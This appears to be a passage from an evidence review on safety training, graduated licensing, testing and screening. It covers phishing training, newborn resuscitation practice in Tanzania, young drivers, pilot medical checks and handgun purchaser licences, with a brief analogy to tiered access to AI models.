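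Hydari and colleagues also show how easily these comparisons mislead. Of the employees who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Only the clickers had seen the training page, but they may already have been more likely to click. After adjusting for stable differences between employees, and for the fact that clicking itself triggers the training, they estimate that the click and the page together raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects differences between employees. Their estimate can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click, because every clicker saw a page.

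The 19% result cannot explain most of the average improvement in San Diego either. The trained groups completed only about 3,700 of their 15,332 training sessions, so at least three-quarters of the nearly 16,000 people in those groups never finished a lesson. Most of the benefit probably came from something much shorter than a lesson, perhaps just being told that they had fallen for a test. Ho and colleagues describe a later experiment in which employees who received training did no better than those who only got emails warning them of the consequences of failing again.

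### When the training page backfired

A similar page had a worse result at a larger company. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022) worked with a logistics, finance and transport firm that sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, 16% more than the other half's 3,087. They were also 27% more likely to go on to take a dangerous action, such as entering a password or enabling macros in an attached file.

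Overconfidence is one possible reason. In a survey after the experiment, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people returned the survey, so this evidence is only suggestive. The San Diego data may also reflect overconfidence. Among employees who had seen static pages, each additional page they finished was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing again. But only people who keep clicking can finish several lessons, and Ho and colleagues' adjustment for earlier failures may not fully account for this.

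In the same experiment, Lain and colleagues also tested short warnings at the top of suspicious emails. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while an equally large group with short warnings clicked 1,427 times, almost two-thirds fewer. Longer warnings that explained why the email looked suspicious did not do significantly better. Employees see a warning as they decide whether to click, so they don't have to remember a lesson. However, the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails. In normal use, some would appear on genuine emails and staff might learn to ignore them, so the reduction may be smaller.

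Ho and colleagues also recommend physical security keys for logging in and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. These technical measures protect people who have already clicked a phishing link.

### Compulsory courses

Compulsory training can reach most employees without reducing clicks on phishing emails. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) ran an experiment at an American financial technology company that about 89% of staff completed. They randomly assigned employees to videos with a quiz, to the same videos followed by interactive exercises, or to a control group that was trained only after the study. Within three months, each of the 12,511 participants got one fake phishing email. Trained employees clicked on 10.5% of these emails and untrained employees on 9.8%. Both groups reported suspicious emails at about the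 same rate, and the interactive exercises made no significant difference.

The control group had only 462 people because the company needed most of its staff to take the course for regulatory reasons. The raw counts are compatible with training having lowered the click rate by about 2 percentage points, raised it by 3.5, or anything in between. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not one as small as San Diego's. Training seemed to reduce clicks on the most convincing emails and increase them on the ones that were easy to spot. In San Diego, the clearest gain was on one of the least convincing emails, which 3.4% of the control group clicked, compared with about 1.1% of trained staff. Only about 45 people in the technology company's control group clicked, so its differences by difficulty are weak evidence.

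Staff at UC San Diego Health must also take a security course every year, a format employers may choose again to meet AI literacy rules. Because everyone had to take it, Ho and colleagues had no untrained group and instead compared people by how long ago they had finished the course. Each additional 30 days multiplied the odds of failing a simulated phishing test by 0.998 (interval 0.996 to 1.000). Employees who had taken the course in the past month did no better than those who had taken it more than a year ago. This suggests that the course had no effect. A benefit that lasted over a year for everyone would produce the same pattern, but that seems unlikely given how quickly people forget other training.

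### How long training lasts

In the studies that Ho and colleagues review, security quiz scores improved right after training, but four to five months later they were no better than before it. One study found that the improvement was gone within a month. Emergency skills fade too. Midwives who had learned to resuscitate newborns scored 94.9% on a practical test right after the course and 81.2% four months later. They took a refresher course a year after the first and still scored 92.7% four months after the refresher, so the second round of training appears to have lasted better.

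Fading can greatly reduce the average benefit of a yearly course. If a course cuts mistakes by 20% at first and the benefit shrinks steadily to nothing over four months, the average reduction over the year is only about 3%. Testing people in the week after the course would show a reduction of about 20%. Repeating the course every four months would raise the average to 10% but take three times as many working hours.

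### Training that reduced deaths and injuries

Newborn resuscitation in Tanzania shows how much the form of training can matter. When a baby doesn't breathe at birth, staff have about a minute to start pushing air into its lungs with a bag and mask. *A one-day "Helping Babies Breathe" course improves simulated performance*, by Ersdal, Vossius and colleagues, evaluated this training at a rural hospital. Seven months later, staff performed better on a simulated birth but handled real births no better than before. According to *Low dose high frequency*, a page from Laerdal, which makes medical training equipment, the share of staff who passed the resuscitation exercise rose from 18% to 74%. However, they did not ventilate more babies, and they stimulated babies less often than before.

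A later programme in Tanzania, Safer Births, replaced the single day of training with frequent short practice. Staff used simulators at work, and facilitators led team exercises. *Practice, Experiences, and Facilitators of Simulation-Based Training During One Year of Implementation* reports 35,101 individual practice sessions and 266 team simulations across 30 health facilities in the first year. Each facility averaged about three individual sessions a day. The programme used local birth data to guide training and give staff feedback.

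*Outcomes of a Program to Reduce Birth-Related Mortality in Tanzania* (Kamala, Ersdal and Moshiro, 2025) reports a three-year trial of Safer Births in those 30 facilities. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all sites eventually join the programme, in random order. According to allAfrica, the study covered about 300,000 mothers and babies, and deaths of newborns soon after birth fell by 40% and deaths of mothers by 75%. Unlike the phishing and pesticide trials, this one measured serious harm directly and found a large reduction.

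The fall in perinatal deaths can't be attributed to training alone. *Healthcare Workers' Perceptions on the "SaferBirths Bundle of Care"* lists new equipment that came with the programme, including a fetal heart monitor, a meter that shows a newborn's heart rate within three seconds, and an improved bag and mask. 2 Minute Medicine's *Safer Births Bundle of Care reduces perinatal mortality in Tanzania* reports that stillbirths did not fall significantly, that the baseline period was short, and that facilities probably under-reported deaths.

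Another study suggests that the practice itself mattered, because some of the gains disappeared once it stopped. *Increase in Newborns Ventilated Within the First Minute of Life* (Vadla, 2023) reports that the ventilation rate for newborns who weren't breathing rose from 8.5% to 12.9% during a simulation training programme, then fell to 10.6% and 9.4% in the years after it ended. Recorded stillbirths of the kind staff can confuse with a baby who needs resuscitation fell from 3.2% to 0.7% while the training ran. The study had no comparison group, so other changes could have contributed.

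Simulation has also helped with shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck behind the mother's pelvic bone after the head is out. *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program*, a review, describes a study that compared births before and after a hospital made simulation training compulsory for all maternity staff. Injuries to the nerves of the baby's arm fell from 9.3% to 2.3% of births with this complication (RR 0.25, interval 0.11 to 0.57). The study was not randomised, but gradual improvements in care are unlikely to explain a fourfold reduction. Staff still handled these births better more than 12 months after training, so not every skill fades within a few months.

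Evidence on surgical team training is more mixed. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a systematic review, found three studies that measured deaths after team training. In the study by Neily and colleagues, deaths fell in both trained and untrained hospitals but fell further in the trained ones, and each extra quarter of training was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. In the study by Forse and colleagues, the death rate fell from 2.7% to 1% nine months after training but rose to 1.5% a year later. The only randomised trial, by Duclos and colleagues, found no significant difference between trained and untrained hospitals, though its confidence interval was wide enough to include a large benefit.

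The successful maternity programmes taught a few physical actions for a specific emergency that was part of the staff's main job. Staff practised them repeatedly where they worked, with facilitators and colleagues. Fake phishing emails also arrive repeatedly at work and give immediate feedback. But in San Diego an employee got only one email a month, saw a lesson only after clicking, and usually closed it without finishing. By contrast, Safer Births staff had simulators installed at work for short, frequent practice. For most office workers, security is also a distraction from their job.

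What the lesson asks people to do may also matter. Hydari and colleagues found that repeat clicking largely disappeared after training pages that clearly asked people to report suspicious emails, while pages that pointed out the warning signs in the email slightly increased it. The Ugandan text messages also asked for one specific action. The phishing study compared different campaigns rather than randomising page designs, so its finding needs its own trial.

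Phishing attackers can also adapt to training, a problem that better teaching may not solve. They can rewrite an email as soon as people learn to recognise it, and they can choose whichever subject fools the most people. A stuck shoulder during birth does not change in response to what midwives learn, and it calls for the same few movements each time.

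## Tests, staged permission and rechecks

Graduated licensing lets new drivers do only the safer kinds of driving at first. Its designers accept that beginners will crash more than other drivers, and try to limit the harm while beginners gain experience. New Zealand introduced the first full system in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*. Florida adopted the first American one in 1996, and *The association between graduated driver licensing laws and travel behaviors among adolescents* reports that every state had some version by 2012.

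The usual system has three stages. A learner may drive only with a fully licensed driver in the car. An intermediate licence allows driving alone, but typically not late at night or with several young passengers. A full licence removes these limits. *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers* (Moore and Morris, 2021) describes the version in New South Wales, Australia. A 16-year-old who passes a written test gets a learner permit, and must hold it for at least 12 months and complete 120 hours of supervised driving. From 17, learners who pass a computer test and a road test can drive alone at up to 90 km/h, with no alcohol in their blood. The speed limit rises to 100 km/h after a year, and a full licence follows two years after that. Most American states apply their rules only to drivers under 18.

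### Effects at 16 and 17

*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011), a Cochrane review, covered 34 studies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia. Crash rates fell in every place that adopted graduated licensing. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per person fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year, with a range of 8% to 27% across five studies. Crashes that caused injuries fell by a median of 21%, but the range was 2% to 46%. The reviewers thought the studies differed too much to combine. The studies compare whole states or countries before and after a law, or with and without one, which the reviewers class among the weaker designs.

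Zhu, Cummings and colleagues combined results from 11 states and one Canadian province in *Graduated driver licensing and motor vehicle crashes involving teenage drivers*. Under graduated licensing, rates of crashes with injuries or deaths were 22% lower among 16-year-olds, 6% lower among 17-year-olds and no different among 18-year-olds.

*Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (McCartt, Teoh and colleagues, 2010), a national study, found that the fatal crash rate among 15- to 17-year-olds was 30% lower in states whose laws the insurers' institute IIHS rated good than in states whose laws it rated poor. Masten's doctoral thesis, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems* (2011), covers 1986 to 2007 and estimates a smaller effect. Where states limited both night driving and passengers, the rate was 26% lower for 16-year-olds and 9% lower for 17-year-olds than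 where there was no special licensing system. Masten thinks the earlier study overestimated the benefit because it controlled less thoroughly for other changes in each state.

The effect is probably smaller at 17 partly because many drivers of that age have already finished the restricted stage. Others who would once have started at 16 are now beginners at 17.

### Which step does the work?

States usually adopt several steps at once, so the Cochrane reviewers could not say which ones mattered most. Masten tried to separate the effects of seven components by comparing states that had chosen different versions of each. A learner permit that lasted 9 to 12 months was associated with 12% fewer drivers aged 16 to 19 in fatal crashes (RR 0.88, interval 0.79 to 0.99). Delaying the full licence until 17 was associated with a 16% reduction, though the interval just includes no effect. Limiting drivers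 to one teenage passenger for at least six months seemed to work better than banning teenage passengers altogether. Masten suggests that teenagers may be more willing to obey a rule they find reasonable, and that a total ban may put more teenage drivers on the road because the same group of friends needs more cars.

A long learner stage delays solo driving, puts some people off getting a licence, allows more practice and keeps an adult in the car. Of these effects, only the practice is training, and the evidence for it is the weakest. States that required 50 to 60 hours of supervised driving had 11% more teenage drivers in fatal crashes than states that required none (interval 3% to 21%). Practice with a parent is unlikely to cause deaths, and Masten suspects that parents give as much of it as they think necessary, whatever the law requires. In 2022, 42 of 50 states had such a requirement,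 according to figures in *Variation in Young Driver Training Requirements by State* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2024).

Australian evidence on the learner stage is also mixed. Moore and Morris cite a study finding that New South Wales reduced teenage crashes when it first required 50 hours of practice in 2000. Two studies found no change in crashes after the state raised the requirement to 120 hours and doubled the minimum permit period to 12 months in 2007. That counts against both Masten's estimate for long permits and the case for requiring more practice.

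Graduated licensing may also work mainly by keeping teenagers off the road, as Louisiana's long and expensive course did. Moore and Morris cite American research in which night and passenger limits made no difference to safety once the researchers accounted for the number of teenagers with licences.

Moore and Morris's own study found that a limit can reduce harm without reducing the number of drivers. In July 2007, New South Wales banned most first-year drivers from carrying more than one passenger under 21 between 11 pm and 5 am. Such trips had accounted for 2.8% of first-year drivers' crashes but 18.3% of the deaths. The researchers used daytime crashes to estimate what would have happened without the ban, and found that crashes on such trips fell by 57%, and deaths and hospital admissions from them by 58%. The ban did not appear to affect how many people got licences.

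The state introduced other rules in the same month, including automatic suspension for first-year drivers caught speeding. The daytime comparison removes the effect of any rule that worked equally well at all hours, but a rule that worked better at night could explain part of the fall.

Results from Queensland, where teenagers also start driving later than in most American states, likewise suggest that graduated licensing has a benefit beyond delaying when people start to drive. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* reports that novice crashes fell faster than other drivers' crashes after the state tightened its system, even after adjusting for the number of novice licences. An earlier, preliminary evaluation estimated a 13% fall in novice crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

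### More deaths at 18

An increase in fatal crashes among older teenagers may offset part of the gain. Masten and two colleagues published the national results in a medical journal, and the State of Connecticut (2011) reprinted the abstract. The table compares states that limited both night driving and passengers with states that had no graduated licensing.

| Age | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year, all states | RR with both limits (95% interval) |
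|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.84) |
| 17 | 36.9 | 0.91 (0.83 to 1.01) |
| 18 | 46.2 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.23) |
| 19 | 44.0 | 1.05 (0.98 to 1.13) |

Fatal crashes are more common at 18 and 19 than at 16, so a small percentage rise at those ages can cancel much of a larger percentage fall at 16. With 100,000 people at each age, the ratios imply about 11 fewer drivers in fatal crashes at 16 and 17 and about 8 more at 18 and 19. These figures are rough because the average rates already include states with graduated licensing. Masten concludes that the gains outweigh the losses and estimates a net reduction of 544 fatal crash involvements over 12 years, or about 45 a year. However, the published RR for all four ages together is 0.97, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.03, which is also compatible with no reduction.

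Researchers disagree about whether the rise at 18 is real. Zhu and colleagues found no change at that age, with a fairly narrow interval (0.95 to 1.04), although only four studies covered 18-year-olds. McCartt and colleagues found a 3% rise under laws rated fair and a 4% fall under laws rated good, neither statistically significant.

They also disagree about the cause. Masten favours the explanation that some teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the rules, then start driving with little practice and no limits. After California introduced graduated licensing, fewer people got licences at 16 and 17 and more got them at 18 and 19. Other states don't have licensing records good enough to repeat the check.

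Tefft, Williams and Grabowski (2014), in *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20*, surveyed 1,039 young Americans and found that 54% had got a licence before 18. Of the others, 44% said that not having a car was an important reason for waiting, 23% cited the special requirements for younger drivers, and 21% said they did not want a restricted licence. Getting a licence before 18 was much more common in richer households, at 79% where income was $100,000 or more and 25% where it was under $20,000.

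Tefft and colleagues conclude there is little evidence that graduated licensing is a major cause of delay. People who blamed the rules were also no quicker to get a licence after turning 18 than people who did not. If they had been waiting for the rules to end, we would expect them to have been quicker. But a fifth of the late starters is still about one in ten of the whole age group, perhaps enough to affect crashes at 18.

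### Late starters in Ohio

Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed 136,643 people under 25 who first took Ohio's road test in 2018. Applicants under 18 needed 24 hours of classroom or online teaching, eight hours with a professional instructor, 50 hours of supervised practice and at least six months with a permit. They also faced limits on their driving after they passed. Applicants aged 18 or over could skip all of this.

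| Age | Failed first road test | Crashes per 1,000 drivers in first 2 months | Crashes per 1,000 drivers in first 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21.6% | 26.0 | 129.7 |
| 17 | 30.9% | 32.5 | 158.3 |
| 18 | 37.5% | 40.6 | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | 44.2% | 31.4 | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | 43.5% | 27.2 | 130.5 |

People who got their licence at 18 had the highest crash rates over both periods. The study can't show whether the course protected the younger drivers, because it had no useful comparison between trained and untrained people of the same age. Nearly everyone under 18 had the lessons, the practice and the limits together, and only 0.8% of the older applicants had taken the course. Walshe and colleagues also had no record of how far anyone drove, and the 16-year-olds may have driven less, partly because the law restricted them.

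In the first two months, 16-year-olds had 36% fewer crashes than 18-year-olds. Income explains some of this gap, which shrank to 31% after adjusting for income and education in the driver's neighbourhood, and to 27% after also adjusting for time with a permit and test results.

The missing course is also hard to blame for the higher crash rate of people who started at 18, because people in the table who started at 21 to 24 skipped it too, yet crashed about as rarely as 16-year-olds. Either a few more years of age make up for the missing training and limits, or people who start at 18 differ in some other way, such as how much they drive.

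Ohio has since extended the requirement to everyone under 21. WCPO's *Beginning Sept. 30, driver's education becomes mandatory for Ohioans under 21* reports that since September 2025 they have all needed the classroom teaching, the professional lessons and the 50 hours of practice. Governor Mike DeWine pointed out that 18- and 19-year-olds have more fatal crashes than 16- and 17-year-olds, and that many of them never had any training. But two-thirds of the licences in the 2018 study went to people under 18, so many 18- and 19-year-old drivers in Ohio have already taken the course. Extending it may still help, if only by making licences slower and more expensive to get, as in Louisiana.

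### What a driving test predicts

In the Ohio study, licence test results predicted some crash risk. Each extra failed attempt was associated with an 11% higher crash rate in the first two months and an 8% higher rate over the year, after adjusting for age and the other factors. The score on the test a driver finally passed barely predicted crashes. Comparing age groups by their test results would be misleading, since 19- and 20-year-olds failed more often than 18-year-olds but crashed less.

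An 8% difference is too small to make the test a good way to decide whom to refuse. On average, 100 new drivers had about 14 crashes in their first year. With an 8% higher crash rate, 100 drivers with one extra failure would have about 15, so refusing them would prevent only one more crash than refusing 100 drivers at random. Ohio refused few people for good, and about 95% of applicants got a licence. Ingles (2025) reports that DeWine complained that too many young people who fail just take the test over and over until they pass.

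The test may still do good that these figures miss, because people practise in order to pass it. But preparing people for a test doesn't necessarily make them safer. Children's Safety Network's *A Fresh Look at the State of Driver Education in America* summarises a study by the road safety agency NHTSA, which found that driver education prepares students well for the exam but that it is unrealistic to expect it to reduce crashes.

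Repeat tests for older drivers also predict crashes better than they prevent them. From 1999 to 2006, New Zealand required drivers aged 80 and over to pass a 20-minute road test every two years, as well as a medical check. An earlier study found that drivers' odds of a crash in the next two years were 33% higher for each test they failed. Yet Keall and Woodbury (2014), in *An analysis of changes in mobility and safety of older drivers*, found no visible change in casualties, compared with drivers in their seventies, when the government introduced or dropped the test.

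Only about 5% of those who took the test ultimately failed it. If they were a third more likely to crash than the rest and drove as much, they would account for about 6.5% of the group's crashes. They probably drove less than average, so the test's effect on crashes would be even smaller and easy to miss in a small age group. Older drivers also found the test very stressful and often gave it as a reason for giving up their licence, and other studies link stopping driving with depression. In New Zealand, doctors now decide which older drivers need a road test.

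### Private pilots and medical checks

Private flying combines tests, stages and rechecks. An American student pilot flies with an instructor, then alone, and must pass a written and a practical test before getting a private pilot certificate. After that, an instructor reviews the pilot's knowledge and flying every two years. Private pilots also used to need a third-class medical certificate from an examiner approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since May 2017, a rule called BasicMed has let many of them see an ordinary doctor and take an online course instead. The rule originally covered flights with up to six people on board, below 18,000 feet and not for hire. It left the flight review in place, so comparing pilots who use BasicMed with those who hold third-class certificates tests only the change in medical checks.

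Mills and Greenhaw (2021), in *Estimated Accident Risk for BasicMed vs. Medically Certified U.S. Pilots*, made the official comparison for the FAA. They followed 28,904 BasicMed pilots and about 95,000 pilots with third-class certificates to the end of 2019. BasicMed pilots had 7.3 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 7.0 for the others, and 1.6 fatal accidents compared with 1.4. After adjusting for age, sex, flying time and medical waivers, the odds of an accident were 9% higher for BasicMed pilots, with an interval from 9% lower to 30% higher. For fatal accidents, the interval ran from 28% lower to 55% higher. BasicMed pilots had more accidents per pilot, but they had spent longer in the study and reported flying about 20% more each year.

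The FAA told Congress in 2023 that "no difference was found" in accident risk, according to AVweb's *FAA Report Says BasicMed Hasn’t Raised Accident Risk*. General Aviation News (2023) quoted the head of a pilots' association as saying the report confirmed that "BasicMed works". But Mills and Greenhaw had warned against reading the result as proof that the two groups are equally safe, and their intervals are too wide to show that.

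Another problem is that every BasicMed pilot in the study had passed an FAA medical examination, typically about four years before the study ended. The results are therefore weak evidence about pilots ten years past their last official check, or people who never had one. An earlier study found 29.8 accidents per 100,000 hours in light sport aircraft, which people can fly without a medical certificate, compared with 12.7 in general aviation. That study did not adjust for differences between the pilots or how they flew.

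The causes of the accidents are better evidence that the change did little harm. Investigators had finished reports on 601 accidents across the two groups and did not name an existing medical condition as a cause in any of them. When illness causes so few accidents, even a good medical check can prevent only a few.

### Gaining experience at lower risk

New drivers improve quickly once they start driving alone. In New South Wales, before the passenger rule, drivers had 8,662 crashes per 100,000 driver-years in their first three months and 4,294 in the last three months of their first year. None of the randomised trials of driver education found an improvement nearly that large. Some of the fall may come from growing up or from changes in how much people drive, but either seems unlikely to halve the crash rate within a year.

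Staged permission makes beginners' first months of driving less dangerous, whereas a course tries to make beginners safer before they start. A supervising adult lowers the chance of a crash, and a passenger limit reduces the number of people in the car if one happens. The night passenger rule affected a small part of most people's driving, so beginners lost little practice, and Moore and Morris found no sign that it slowed learning. Night crashes with several passengers stayed lower in the second and third years of driving, after the limit had ended, and passengers and other road users gained nearly all the benefit. In the American studies they cite, the benefits ended when the limits did, so lasting changes in behaviour may depend on the rule or on how well the police enforce it.

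Staged permission reduces harm from inexperience, but people who intend harm gain experience like anyone else. A restricted stage on a driving licence or in tiered access to an AI model may only delay them, unless somebody notices a warning sign and withdraws permission.

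## Screening people before they get access

Screening is meant to stop people who intend harm before they start. American handgun laws are some of the best evidence on whether it works, because states screen buyers in different ways and a few have changed their rules. Federal law makes licensed dealers run a background check, which searches criminal and other records and usually takes minutes. If the check is unfinished after three business days, the dealer may complete the sale. Federal law doesn't require private sellers to check buyers, and *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026) cites survey estimates that 28% to 43% of guns come from somewhere other than a licensed dealer.

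Some states extend the background check to private sales. Others require people to get a purchaser licence, also called a permit-to-purchase, from the police before they buy a handgun from anyone. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* (Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues, 2024) lists eight such states and the District of Columbia. Unlike under the federal default, someone whose licence application is still pending can't buy.

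### What Connecticut's law combined

Connecticut began requiring a handgun licence in October 1995. According to HuffPost's *Connecticut Gun Control Law Sharply Reduced Gun-Related Violence, Report Says*, buyers had to complete an eight-hour safety course and apply in person to the police, who ran a background check. The minimum age rose from 18 to 21, and the rules covered both private and dealer sales.

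These parts work in different ways. The check screens out people with a disqualifying record. The age limit bars every 19-year-old from buying a handgun, even one with a clean record. The application takes time, so nobody can buy a first handgun on the day they decide they want one. The course teaches safe handling, which mainly affects accidents. Because one law introduced all of these together, we can't tell from a later fall in deaths which part caused it.

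From 1921, Missouri required handgun buyers to get a licence from the local sheriff, which involved a background check but no course. The state repealed the law on August 28, 2007. The repeal therefore removed screening and delay but no training requirement.

### Building a synthetic Connecticut

Homicide fell across the United States in the late 1990s, so comparing Connecticut before and after its 1995 permit-to-purchase handgun law would make the national decline look like an effect of the law. In *Association between Connecticut's permit-to-purchase handgun law and homicides*, Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015) used a synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the law.

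The researchers started with 39 states that had no handgun licensing law of this kind during the period. An algorithm weighted these states so that their combined homicide trend nearly matched Connecticut's before the law. Most states got a weight of zero. According to the magazine Governing, the final mixture contained Rhode Island, New Hampshire, Nevada, Maryland and California. The researchers then compared the firearm homicide rate of this "synthetic Connecticut" with the real state's over the ten years after 1995.

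The actual gun homicide rate was 40% lower than the synthetic state's, a difference Governing reported as 296 fewer deaths. Homicides without a gun did not fall relative to the synthetic state. This is some evidence against better policing or a stronger economy as the explanation, since either would probably have reduced both kinds of killing.

When researchers repeat the procedure on the 39 comparison states, the best possible result is that Connecticut shows the largest fall of the 40, which would happen by chance one time in 40. The method also assumes that the states that matched Connecticut before 1995 would have kept matching it, which is hard to check. Maryland extended its own background checks to private sales in 1996, one year into the comparison.

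### Estimates for Connecticut and Missouri

Later studies covered longer periods and also looked at suicide. *Effects of changes in permit-to-purchase handgun laws in Connecticut and Missouri* (2015) covers suicides up to 2012. McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, in *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, followed both states to 2017. Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019), in *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design*, applied a different method to Missouri data up to 2016.

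| Study | Connecticut, firearm homicide | Connecticut, firearm suicide | Missouri, firearm homicide | Missouri, firearm suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudolph and colleagues | −40% | | | |
| *Effects of changes in permit-to-purchase handgun laws in Connecticut and Missouri* | | −15.4% | | +16.1% |
| McCourt and colleagues | −27.8% | −23.2% to −40.5% | +47.3% | +23.5% |
| Hasegawa and colleagues | | | +17% to +27% | |

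In every estimate, deaths fell after a state adopted a licence and rose after a state dropped one. The size of the change varies a great deal, and the work on Missouri shows why.

Hasegawa and colleagues compared the change in Missouri's firearm homicide rate with the change in the eight neighbouring states. Missouri's rate averaged 4.7 per 100,000 people in the nine years up to 2007 and 6.1 in the nine years after, a rise of 1.4. The neighbouring states' average rose by 0.2, from 4.2 to 4.4. If Missouri's rate would otherwise have risen by the same amount as its neighbours' average, it would have been 4.9, so the repeal added 1.2, or about 24%.

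But Missouri started with a higher gun homicide rate than most of its neighbours, and the recession that began at about the same time may have affected states with high rates differently. The researchers therefore compared Missouri with two groups of neighbours separately. In Arkansas, Illinois and Tennessee, which had higher rates than Missouri, the average rose by 0.1, so the estimated effect of the repeal is 1.3. In the five states with lower rates, it rose by 0.5, so the estimated effect is 0.9. If the recession's effect on Missouri lay between its effects on the two groups, the repeal raised firearm homicide by between 17% and 27%.

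The published interval for this range, 11% to 35%, accounts only for random variation in the number of deaths. The researchers also ran the calculation for other states that had no such repeal. Two of the 37 other states had a larger "effect" than Missouri when compared with their less violent neighbours, and one of 36 did when compared with their more violent ones. A rise as large as Missouri's appears by chance in roughly one state in 13 to 18, so the interval understates the uncertainty.

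McCourt and colleagues' estimate of a 47% rise in gun homicides is probably too high. They also found that Missouri's homicides without a gun rose by 18.1%, and a handgun law should not affect those much. Whatever raised those killings probably raised shootings too. If it raised both by the same proportion, the part of the rise specific to guns is 1.473/1.181, or about 25%, close to Hasegawa and colleagues' figure. In the same year as the repeal, Missouri also passed a Stand Your Ground law, which widens the right to kill in self-defence. Of 16 other states that adopted such laws around that time, only Oklahoma had a larger rise than Missouri on either comparison, so the Stand Your Ground law is unlikely to explain all of Missouri's rise.

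### Injuries, young people and partners

Doucette and colleagues estimated that hospital admissions for gunshot injuries fell by 32.3% in Maryland after it adopted a licence in 2013 and rose by 35.7% in Missouri. The Maryland result covers only three years, and the gap between the state and its synthetic control had begun to change before the law took effect. The Missouri result depends heavily on North Carolina, which made up 74% of synthetic Missouri. When the researchers left it out, the estimated rise shrank by about a fifth and was no longer statistically significant.

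*Examining the impacts of firearm purchaser licensing laws on firearm deaths* (Kennedy, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) looked at deaths among people aged 15 to 24. In Connecticut, firearm homicide and suicide fell in most age groups. In Missouri, firearm suicide rose in all of them, but the homicide results were less consistent. Results were mixed in Maryland and in Michigan, which repealed part of its law in 2012. The Connecticut figures for people under 21 reflect the higher age limit as well as the licence, so they are weak evidence about the effect of screening.

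Oliphant, Crifasi and colleagues (2025), in *Association of firearm purchaser licensing laws with intimate partner homicide*, found that killings by current or former partners rose by 21% after Missouri repealed its licensing law, and those with a gun rose by 27.6%. The rise in gun killings was clear for Black victims, but the change for white victims was not significant. Connecticut and Maryland, which adopted a licence, showed no significant change in partner killings with a gun. Screening ought to help against domestic violence, since many abusers have a record, so the lack of a visible benefit in those two states is disappointing. However, these killings are few enough in a small state that a real fall would be easy to miss.

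### The critics' case

Critics object that the evidence comes from very few places. Connecticut and Maryland are the only states that adopted a licence requirement in the past 30 years and still have it. Missouri was the only state to have fully repealed one until Iowa did so in 2021 and North Carolina in 2023. Those two repeals should eventually supply new evidence. The studies also come from a small circle of researchers. Degli Esposti and colleagues found that one person had co-written seven of the 17 synthetic control studies in their review.

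The Crime Prevention Research Center, a group sceptical of gun control, makes the most specific criticisms of the Connecticut result. Its *Bloomberg's School of Public Health Cherry Picked Claim* (2015) points out that the state's firearm homicide rate had already fallen from 4.5 per 100,000 in 1993 to 3.13 in 1995, faster than the national rate. It also says the result depends on stopping in 2005, when the rate was 1.88, because the rate was back up to 2.62 a year later. Between 1995 and 2010 the rate fell by 12.5% in Connecticut and 31% in the Northeast, so on that comparison the state did about 27% worse than its region. *Weak Bloomberg Study Draws Unfounded Conclusions* (2015), from the firearm industry's trade association, NSSF, also accuses the researchers of choosing convenient years.

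Some of the Center's criticism is unfair. It treats the 40% as the raw fall between 1995 and 2005, which happens to be the same size, but the study compared the state with its synthetic version over the whole ten years. Single years are also a poor guide in a small state. Connecticut had roughly 90 gun homicides in 2006, and chance alone could move that number by about 20 either way.

The period studied does affect the estimates, however. When McCourt and colleagues extended the data to 2017, the estimated reduction in homicide shrank from 40% to 28%. The choice of method matters for suicide too. Degli Esposti and colleagues report that a conventional time-series analysis found a similar fall in Connecticut's firearm suicides but did not reproduce the rise in Missouri's.

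A dispute about Philadelphia shows how far such choices can change a result. *Debate over effect of reduced prosecutions on urban homicides* (2023) describes a paper that attributed about 70 extra homicides a year to a prosecutor's lenient policies. When other researchers varied the data and the model, quite a few reasonable versions showed homicides falling. Nobody has found a reversal like that for Missouri, though the estimates for Connecticut could shrink further.

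The research organisation RAND has reviewed American gun studies since 2016, and its ratings of the evidence summarise the dispute fairly. *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (RAND, 2020) found limited evidence that purchaser licences reduce suicide. The final scheduled edition of the review (RAND, 2026) covers 207 studies and reports increased confidence that licences may reduce homicide.

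### Do the training hours contribute anything?

Deaths rose when Missouri dropped a gun licence that required no course, which suggests that a licence can reduce deaths without any training. Training also addresses only a small part of the problem. Of the 48,830 Americans killed by guns in 2021, 53.9% died by suicide and 42.9% by homicide. All other causes, including accidents, made up about 3%, so a course that prevented every fatal accident would barely change the total.

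The best test of training hours alone concerns permits to carry a hidden gun in public, which are separate from licences to buy one. Donohue, Benavides and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bruen*, collected every change in state training requirements and fees from 2000 to 2022. In states that must give a permit to anyone who isn't disqualified, changes in training hours or fees had no detectable effect on the number of permits, violent crime, gun theft or accidental shootings.

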